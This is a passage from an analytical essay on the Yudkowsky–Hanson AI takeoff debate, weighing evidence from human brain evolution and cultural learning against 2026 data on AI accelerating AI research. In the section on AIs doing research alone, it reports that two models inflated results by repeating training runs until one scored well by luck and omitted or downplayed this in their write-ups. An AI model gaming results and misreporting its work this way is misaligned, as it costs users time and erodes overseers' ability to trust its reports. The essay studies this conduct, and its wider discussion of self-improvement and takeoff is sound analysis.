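| It stops rising at human size | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The pattern in the third row, which Yudkowsky wanted to rule out, fits as well as the others. The true curve for brain size alone is flatter than any of these, because some of the gains came from changes in the brain's design.

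Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He was unsure how much to conclude from a factor of four, since difficult births may have limited the size of human heads. He noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and that von Neumann's was not visibly larger than average. Among people, brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3, though later large studies found values closer to 0.2, so size accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in IQ.

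His better argument came from economics. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking is worth little, the body should use the saved energy elsewhere and the brain should shrink. Brains grew instead, so he concluded that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. He acknowledged that this argument shows the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size.

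Brains would also grow if energy became easier to get, even if their algorithms stayed the same. The neuroscientists Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an ape with a human's body and number of neurons would have to eat raw food for more than nine hours a day. They suggested that cooking removed this limit. Herman Pontzer and colleagues found in 2016 that humans burn about 400 more calories a day than chimpanzees of the same size, so human energy use did increase. If food became easier to get, brains could have expanded even though each extra gram brought less benefit than the last.

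The timing is uncertain. The oldest good evidence of cooking dates from about 780,000 years ago, when brains had already been growing for more than a million years. Meat and pounded roots may have supplied the energy earlier. Yudkowsky's inference would be stronger if brains turned out to have grown well before diets improved, and weaker if they grew soon after each improvement.

### A scaled-up primate brain

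The third step also requires human brains to be built much like other primate brains. If evolution had added a complicated new organ, the comparison would provide little evidence about small improvements to an existing design.

Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what they expected for a primate brain of that size. Primates pack neurons densely, while larger rodent brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms.

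Chimpanzees have roughly 28 billion neurons, about a third as many as humans. The difference is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that supports planning and language, where humans have about 16 billion neurons and chimpanzees have about 7 billion, an estimate based on one hemisphere from one animal. Yudkowsky had also written that the human prefrontal cortex is six times too large for a primate of our size. In 2016 Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that this region has about 8 percent of the cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, so it seems to have grown along with the rest of the cortex.

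Yudkowsky's premise is well supported on this point. However, neuron counts do not show how a brain is wired, and he thought better algorithms were responsible for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He reasoned that if a larger chimpanzee-like brain had been enough, evolution could have produced one quickly, because the size of an organ is easy to change. Experiments support the claim that size is easy to change. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains, and after only two generations the two lines differed in brain size by 9 percent. Large-brained females did better on a test of telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young.

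Comparisons with other large animals suggest that having many neurons is not enough to produce human intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. A study of long-finned pilot whales, which used a different counting method, estimated 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice the human number. If that figure is right, the human advantage must also depend on wiring, hands, language or social life. A map of the wiring differences between humans and chimpanzees would help most to explain that advantage, especially if researchers could trace the differences to a few genetic changes.

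### How steady selection was

The first step is weaker. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that selection for intelligence had almost certainly become stronger among hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, because their success depended more on having a better brain as they accomplished more with it. This is a problem for the argument because brains could have improved at a steady rate per million years even if each unit of selection achieved less and less.

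In 2024 Thomas Püschel and colleagues analyzed fossil brain sizes spanning seven million years and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in more recent ones such as Neanderthals and modern humans. Either easier improvements or stronger selection would produce this pattern, so fossils cannot distinguish between the two.

Yudkowsky tried to limit the problem with a standard result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage of *s*, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2*s*. In a population of size N, this takes about 2 ln(N)/*s* generations. The table uses a population of 500,000 and generations of 25 years.

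| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 6 percent | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3 percent | 0.6 percent | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03 percent | 0.06 percent | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

If successive improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, brain evolution should have nearly stopped. Yudkowsky concluded that the advantages could not have shrunk very much.

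The formula limits gains in *fitness*, though, and an AI needs gains in *ability*. When animals compete with each other, a tiny improvement in ability can bring a large gain in fitness, for example if everyone wants the cleverest mate or if hominids mostly need to outwit other hominids. Yudkowsky mentioned the case of mate choice and agreed that an AI working on protein folding would get no such reward for being slightly better.

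The formula also follows one new mutation at a time, but brain size and intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants with very small effects. Selection can raise the average of either trait by making many of these variants slightly more common, before any one of them has spread through the whole population. In the yeast experiments on sex, much of the adaptation came from variants the population already had. Brain evolution could therefore have continued at a good pace even if each variant contributed little.

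Another reason he doubted diminishing returns was that a single species came to dominate. If each advance had been much harder than the last, he argued, slower species should have almost caught up, and chimpanzees might by now have a simple language. But humans did have close rivals in the Neanderthals, who had brains as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so, by driving them extinct or occupying their niche. If so, we would expect a lone survivor whether or not returns diminished.

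Ancient DNA could settle some of this by showing how strongly selection acted on genes involved in the brain. In 2007, John Hawks and colleagues estimated that human genetic change has sped up a hundredfold since farming began, although Yudkowsky noted that much of this change may involve diet and skin color. DNA from hominids older than a few hundred thousand years rarely survives, so it may not be possible to study the most important period this way.

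### Individual minds and accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead argues, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), that people succeed mainly because they inherit techniques no individual could have invented. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. They had copied the local practice of eating a fern called nardoo, but apparently left out steps that make it safe. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked the knowledge the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations.

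Experiments with young children support the same conclusion. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent right on physical tasks, which covered space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored 74 percent and the chimpanzees 36. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others. Older children would have outscored the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too, but by then they would also have learned more from other people.

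If Henrich is right, the gap between a city and a troop of chimpanzees exaggerates the difference between one human mind and one chimpanzee mind. A small change in how reliably animals copy skills can also have a sudden effect. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how long a skill survives as animals copy it from each other. If each attempt to copy succeeds with probability p, a chain lasts 1 ÷ (1 − p) attempts on average. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average from 10 attempts to 20, and raising it to 99 percent gives 100. The same formula describes a chain reaction with k below 1. Culture could therefore have taken off without a comparable jump in reasoning.

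Recent studies suggest that chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture, so the human version may differ in degree rather than in kind. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave chimpanzees in Zambia a box that released peanuts only if they fetched a ball, held a drawer open, and put the ball inside. None of 66 animals solved it in three months. After the team trained one chimpanzee in each group to do it, 14 others learned. The same year, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared chimpanzees' genes and tool use across 35 sites in Africa. They found that groups linked by past migration tended to share the most complex sets of tools, which suggests that females carried techniques between groups when they moved.

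Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people do not become scientists. The bonobo Kanzi learned to use hundreds of symbols and understood many spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child, but he never mastered grammar. Yudkowsky similarly expected that chimpanzees would not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain.

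He also doubted that large groups are a good substitute for better individuals. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a "World Team" that more than 50,000 people joined at some point. Four young stars advised the team, which chose each move by majority vote. Kasparov won after four months, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game. Voting is a poor way to combine ideas, so the match is weaker evidence about a well-organized laboratory.

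The important question for AI is whether anything like the gain from culture can happen again, and Yudkowsky argued both sides. Speech and writing may have been one-time gains, because minds that can already pass on knowledge cannot cross that threshold again. But people pass on knowledge slowly and inaccurately, while AIs could copy complete skills, so humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold. Even so, that first 1 percent could have brought most of the benefit. In his example, a thousand beings who share a little knowledge outperform a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share perfectly might not outperform a hundred million who share a little. The printing press suggests that better sharing kept bringing gains long after speech and writing.

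Stone tools provide a partial test of whether large brains or cumulative culture came first. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make tools from the last 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the number stayed within, or only slightly above, what people can manage without inherited techniques. Then it rose rapidly, after most of the growth in brain size had already happened. This suggests that large brains came first and made cumulative culture possible, although earlier knowledge about plants or wood would have left few traces. Older tools that clearly required many inherited steps would be evidence that culture drove brain growth.

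### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the most influential objection in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), which also argued that weaker self-improving systems will come before strong ones. He pointed out that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so there might be simple changes that would make them much better at these things but that selection had not favored. Human evolution could then have been continuous in whatever selection favored at the time, and abrupt only in technology, which evolution was not selecting for.

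Evolution also acts mostly on individuals, and knowledge that lets a species take over the planet may hardly benefit the person who passes it on. AI companies, by contrast, try to make useful systems from the start. Christiano expected them to notice and exploit simple improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did among hominids.

Ngo thought this plausible but unproven. He gave even odds that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. He put a 45 percent chance on their lacking advanced cultural skills mainly because selection for those skills was weak, 40 percent on it being mainly because the skills are of little use without better minds, and 15 percent on it being mainly because the skills are too complex. Language, for instance, is hard for evolution to start because it needs both a speaker and a listener.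 But altruism has similar problems and often evolved anyway, perhaps because it began among relatives.

He was more doubtful that people would find every simple and powerful improvement to AI, and put the chance at 30 percent. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early versions in 1969. If computing power grows while everyone overlooks an idea, the jump may be larger when someone tries it. Engineers also leave most of a network's design to an automatic training process, and may train it on whatever is easy to measure. They could then miss valuable abilities for much the same reason as evolution did.

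In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for general capability. He argued that this explains why evolution took so long to produce human intelligence, but not why so small a change to a chimpanzee-like brain opened up so many new abilities at once. The change had to be small because evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes. He concluded that some designs gain a great deal of breadth from a small addition, regardless of the search process that finds them. He also rejected the assumption that a system with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the effect, on the grounds that chimpanzees had not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

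Yudkowsky is right that the gain was large even given Christiano's point. But comparing humans with living chimpanzees makes the gain look more sudden than it was, because the intermediate species are extinct. *Homo erectus* made hand axes, spread from Africa as far as Java, and lasted well over a million years. An engineer who regularly tested the breadth of hominids' abilities would probably have noticed progress long before the first farm. The intermediate species had far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet, so a gradual rise in ability can still lead to an abrupt change in its consequences.

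Breeding animals for social learning, as Kotrschal's team bred guppies for brain size, would test Christiano's idea directly. If a few dozen generations produced animals that could build on one another's discoveries, natural selection had probably failed to produce something easy to evolve. If strong selection brought only slow improvement, the human case would be stronger evidence of a rare and powerful design.

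### Whether our own existence biases the sample

Anyone who studies the evolution of intelligence lives on a planet where every step toward it succeeded, even if that happens on only one planet in a vast number. Shulman and Bostrom examined how far this undermines the inference that intelligence was not very hard to produce.

The answer partly depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of all the people created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one in a hundred people is after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also treat your existence as evidence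 for possibilities with more people. This exactly cancels the first effect and returns the probability to one half.

Under the second assumption, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves often. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this conclusion could outweigh almost any biological evidence, which some people may find hard to accept. Under the first assumption, we can't infer how hard it was for humans to evolve from the fact that they did, so we have to rely on other clues.

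Intelligence in other animals is one clue to how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since developed memory and tool use independently. They are fairer evidence than our own evolution because our existence did not require them to develop these abilities. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to interpret this. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the last stretch from crow or chimpanzee to human may be very hard, or the wormlike ancestor may, by rare luck, have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

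The other clue is timing, because if Hanson is right about hard steps, two of them are unlikely to fall close together. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought this interval too short for even one. His conclusion follows if the step became possible only once apes had evolved. But if earlier birds or mammals could also have taken it, many lineages had the chance for much longer, and the rise of humans could still have been a rare accident.

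The bias therefore allows for some luck but makes a long run of lucky steps between apes and humans very unlikely. That moderately supports Yudkowsky's claim that the last stretch was smooth. An intelligent species that evolved independently on another planet, starting from an early nervous system, would be far stronger evidence, especially if its nervous system had a different origin. A step that evolution reached only by luck may also be easy to engineer. Yudkowsky's example was the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has hardly ever produced and people make easily. But evolution has not produced anything well beyond human intelligence, so neither clue shows how returns behave above that level.

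### From evolved brains to trained networks

Most of this argument took place before modern AI systems existed. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. His main comparison was human evolution. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the comparison fails because of how people came to learn from each other.

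Evolution adjusts genes once a generation, whereas a brain learns all the time. A thirty-year-old has nearly a billion seconds of experience. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Culture let people pass it on, so progress could build on what they learned during their lives instead of relying on much slower genetic change. Pope argued that AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because training changes the network's internal connections directly, and engineers can copy the result or reuse the data. He still thought that AIs might speed up their own development by doing AI research, but he saw no reason to expect a sudden gain like the one humans made.

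This is a strong objection to using human culture to predict what AI training will do, but it does not show that better brain designs bring small returns. Its strength also depends on which part of human history matters. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, reviewed the debate in January 2025 and agreed that Pope had identified real differences. But Byrnes put more weight on the fact that people invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying them with the answers. They came up with ideas, kept the ones that worked, and built on them with no fixed end. A network that learns from human writing is more like a student who inherits a culture. Byrnes thought AI's abilities could still rise sharply if it moved from learning what people already know to this kind of open-ended discovery.

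In another essay that June, Byrnes argued that the human cortex runs a fairly simple general learning method that AI researchers had not yet found. He expected a system built on it to go from unimpressive to superintelligent with little further research. Ordinary networks could keep improving smoothly until then, so their progress would give little warning. The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, which is some evidence that the method is simple, but nobody has written the method down, and its simplicity remains a guess.

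In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares still treat the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains as a sign that a mind can cross an important threshold without looking very different inside. But they mostly use evolution to argue that training a mind to achieve one thing can leave it wanting something else. Natural selection favored people who found energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. That argument could be correct even if AI improved slowly, so it isn't evidence about the speed of a takeoff.

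Trained networks can provide evidence that fossils cannot, because engineers know how much computing power and data went into each network. Pope's view would gain support if abilities kept rising in proportion to those inputs, including in systems that learn from their own discoveries. A small design change that suddenly let one system master many unrelated fields, with the same data and computing power as its predecessor, would be much closer to what Yudkowsky thought happened to humans' ancestors.

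## What AI's part in AI research shows so far

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors. Yudkowsky had expected a sharp break from earlier history at about this stage, so there is now some direct evidence against which to test his account and Hanson's. The self-improvement loop is still incomplete. People decide what to train and pay for the chips, and the improvements an AI finds usually benefit its successor.

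### A mediocre self-improver before a great one

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that people will have an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before they have one that is great at it. The mediocre one would speed up research a little and the next would speed it up more, so the feedback loop would develop over several years. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, which is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's forecast.

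When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky mainly disputed the length of the interval. He returned to the chain reaction, in which raising k from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a process that stops into one that never does. He added that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards. By analogy, he thought a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month, or possibly an hour.

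The chain reaction supports his argument less than he suggested, because the two cases take a long time to diverge. After 100 generations, a single improvement has led to about 95 improvements in the first case and 105 in the second, including the original. If each generation is a new model and takes two months, 100 generations take almost 17 years. A sudden change requires either very short generations or a k that moves well past 1 soon after reaching it. Christiano's argument has a similar gap, since the order in which the two AIs arrive doesn't determine how many years separate them.

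### Returns on research effort

In 2008 neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky estimated how quickly AI research gets harder as it advances. Forecasters now express this as r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many equally capable AIs.

Suppose that AIs do all the research and nobody adds any chips. If R is the research done so far and S is the efficiency of the software, then

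S = R^r and dR/dt = S, so dR/dt = R^r.

This is Yudkowsky's folded equation, with r as the exponent. Progress speeds up without any new hardware if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. In the economists' notation, r is 1 ÷ (1 − φ), so the φ of about 0.8 for chips gives an r of 5, and the φ of minus 1.7 for the American economy gives an r of about 0.4.

The table shows how long it would take to make software about a thousand times as efficient, which is ten doublings, if the first doubling took three months.

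| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.3 times as long | 13 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 8 months |

Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied such figures to AI as a whole and concluded that progress could plausibly accelerate through software alone once AIs did all the research.

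Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of the effect in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They used a central starting value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that covers every row of the table, and assumed that r falls as software approaches its physical limits. They gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' worth would. Both outcomes would be extraordinary, but they are milder than Yudkowsky's takeoff in weeks or hours. They would also happen on human timescales, which he thought was unlikely for an AI.

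### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

These estimates treat research effort as one quantity, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the AIs multiply while the chips do not, each AI has fewer chips to experiment with. Economists often describe such a case with a formula in which labor and computing contribute equally at the start:

progress = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

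The number ρ (rho) measures how well labor and computing can replace each other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of computing limits the speed of progress, however much labor is added. With a ρ of −1, unlimited labor can only double that speed. The limit rises to about 5.7 times the original speed at −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2. At zero there is no limit, but doubling labor multiplies the speed by only about 1.4.

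Studies of ordinary industries often find a clearly negative ρ. Davidson argued in 2025 that these figures probably exaggerate the obstacle for AI research, because very capable researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. The opposing view is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and that large experiments use far more computing as the best models grow.

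Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labor could easily replace computing. In the other, which used the same data but required experiments to keep pace with the size of the leading models, labor could hardly replace computing at all. Staff and computing had grown together, so their separate effects were hard to distinguish. Yudkowsky had described the same difficulty with Moore's law in 2008.

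In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that both sides of the debate were relying on weaker data than most people realized. A company could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. Such a test would reveal more about a takeoff than another decade of trends in which computing power and the number of researchers rise together.

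### AIs doing research on their own

Epoch AI has tested whether an AI can carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way to train an AI after its initial training. The models had no internet access. The researchers compared them with a human-written paper that neither had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model could use 3,000 hours of processor time on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars.

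Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. After the researchers corrected for the slowdown, the figure was 15 percent, and most of that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. In Owen's longer report, the figure for Fable 5 is 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

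Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, even though their own notes indicated that this would mislead. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. An AI that reports its research this way saves the people using it less time than it seems to, because someone has to check all of its work.

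Newer models that probably knew the paper did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the human method, and Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up. So the models had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on these case studies, points out that most evaluations use narrow tasks with easily checked results. Research also requires people to decide which question is worth asking and whether an answer means anything.

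These tests are small. Epoch AI used a single paper as its standard, a published success that many human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match. Both models were older than the best ones available by late 2026. But the tests show that AI can be very good at the engineering while remaining poor at the project as a whole, as Christiano's mediocre self-improver would be.

### The speedup at one company

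People and AIs working together have achieved much more. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the great majority of people its author met at leading AI companies in May wrote code entirely through AI systems. That autumn, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated how much difference this made at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined its test results, the computing used for training, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had advanced 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval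 of 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, the kind at which AI has improved most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR's own capability researchers, reports that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

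Outsiders cannot check the most important reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis behind that finding.

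Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

1. An AI's capability depends on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If growth in training computing has not sped up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
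2. Software progress depends about equally on labor and on computing for experiments. Labor alone must therefore rise by the square of the speedup, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally estimated a twelvefold gain. Cotra explains that tenfold labor means each researcher would think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast, which is more than having ten times as many researchers. Yudkowsky insisted on the same distinction in 2008.

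A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the tests of AIs working alone. Readers discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa, also of METR, calculated that if half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and coding cannot replace that work, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output. For a tenfold gain, AI must also have sped up most of the thinking, planning and checking. Unreleased models may be able to do that, or labor may have risen by much less and something else contributed.

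*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that growth in computing could be a large part of the explanation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. The paper models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tripling software progress with the same computing takes about 7.4 times as much labor, but if computing rises in step with labor, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli calculates that this growth in computing would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

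This affects which loop is operating. If AI mostly speeds up research by making it worth buying more chips, the speed of the loop depends on factories, electricity and investors. Yudkowsky's faster takeoff requires AI to improve software on roughly the hardware it already has. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing as the explanation, but that doesn't cover computing for experiments. Published figures on how computing for experiments has grown at Anthropic would help a lot to settle which loop is operating.

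The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly accepted METR's estimate. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group calculates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Counting 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives about the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

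All the forecasters in the group now expect that by the end of 2027 a company will probably have an AI that can replace its best human researchers, unless it deliberately slows down. Their simplest method extends the recent pace in a straight line and gives 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Among runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup, the median date is February 2027. Requiring those runs to also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because AI's contribution appears to grow more slowly in the runs that remain.

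The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gave the observed result less than a 4 percent chance may also have the wrong equations, which discarding the failed runs does not fix. The group acknowledged that it did not know why the model was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

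Christiano has become much more worried about speed. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies do not slow down. In another episode, Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent.

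AI has made a noticeable but limited contribution to AI research for at least several months. Yudkowsky guessed that this interval would last a month or less, so the evidence already favors Christiano on its length. It is not yet clear how the interval will end. A speedup of 1.7 is consistent with both an early stage of an explosion and a one-time gain from automating the engineering.

### Output and productivity

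The economy shows no sign of a new growth mode. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in "U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter" (November 2026). At that rate it would double in about 16 years, close to the 15 years that Hanson gave in 2008 for the industrial economy. Part of the growth came from investment in AI, and building a data center adds to output whether or not the AI it runs turns out to be useful.

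Productivity is a better test of what AI contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." (November 2026) that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If a leading AI company really has doubled the pace of its research, hardly any of the benefit has reached the rest of the economy so far.

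This refutes neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky. In Hanson's illustration, the first year of a new growth mode raises the growth rate by only about 0.25 percentage points, too little to detect in one quarter's figures. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that AI might have little effect on economic output before it became overwhelmingly powerful, partly because regulation would keep it out of sectors such as housing and medicine.

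The evidence fits less well with a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and then transformed the economy within a year or two, the one-year doubling would come first, and the takeoff would be fast by his definition. AI research could therefore speed up gradually inside companies while the world outside changed abruptly.

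### How far the gains have spread

Hanson expected useful discoveries to leak to competitors. *Open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, provide one test of this. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Moonshot had promised to release the parameters by 4 November and did so that day, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026).

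The near tie lasted days. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis's "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)" (November 2026). Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on 3 December. Open models have followed the leading models closely enough to support Hanson's argument, but the leading models have kept moving ahead.

Comparing released models also makes the gap look smaller than it is, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, a rival six months behind lacks as much progress as used to take a year. There is no evidence yet that rivals' delays have shrunk to match.

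METR's figures could be read as an early sign of a local takeoff, since progress sped up 1.9-fold at Anthropic but only 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. METR said the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its competitors tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. One year of data from one company cannot rule out either explanation.

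Anthropic removed METR's evidence to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That makes sense only if other companies could use its discoveries. The leading systems of 2026 are similar enough for many methods to transfer, whereas Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that AIs of different designs would gain little from each other's improvements. But the decision also shows a company protecting its lead, as Shulman had predicted. Christiano now worries that rivals will steal the best models or the methods for making them. Theft would help to prevent a local takeoff, though Hanson had imagined this happening peacefully.

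### What Yudkowsky and Hanson have said about the record

The two men first argued over modern evidence in October 2017, after DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, with no examples of human play. Within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Yudkowsky cited the program as support for an abrupt takeoff. He argued that centuries of human knowledge about Go had turned out to be unnecessary, and that one company had pulled ahead with a fairly simple design instead of combining many parts from a market of suppliers.

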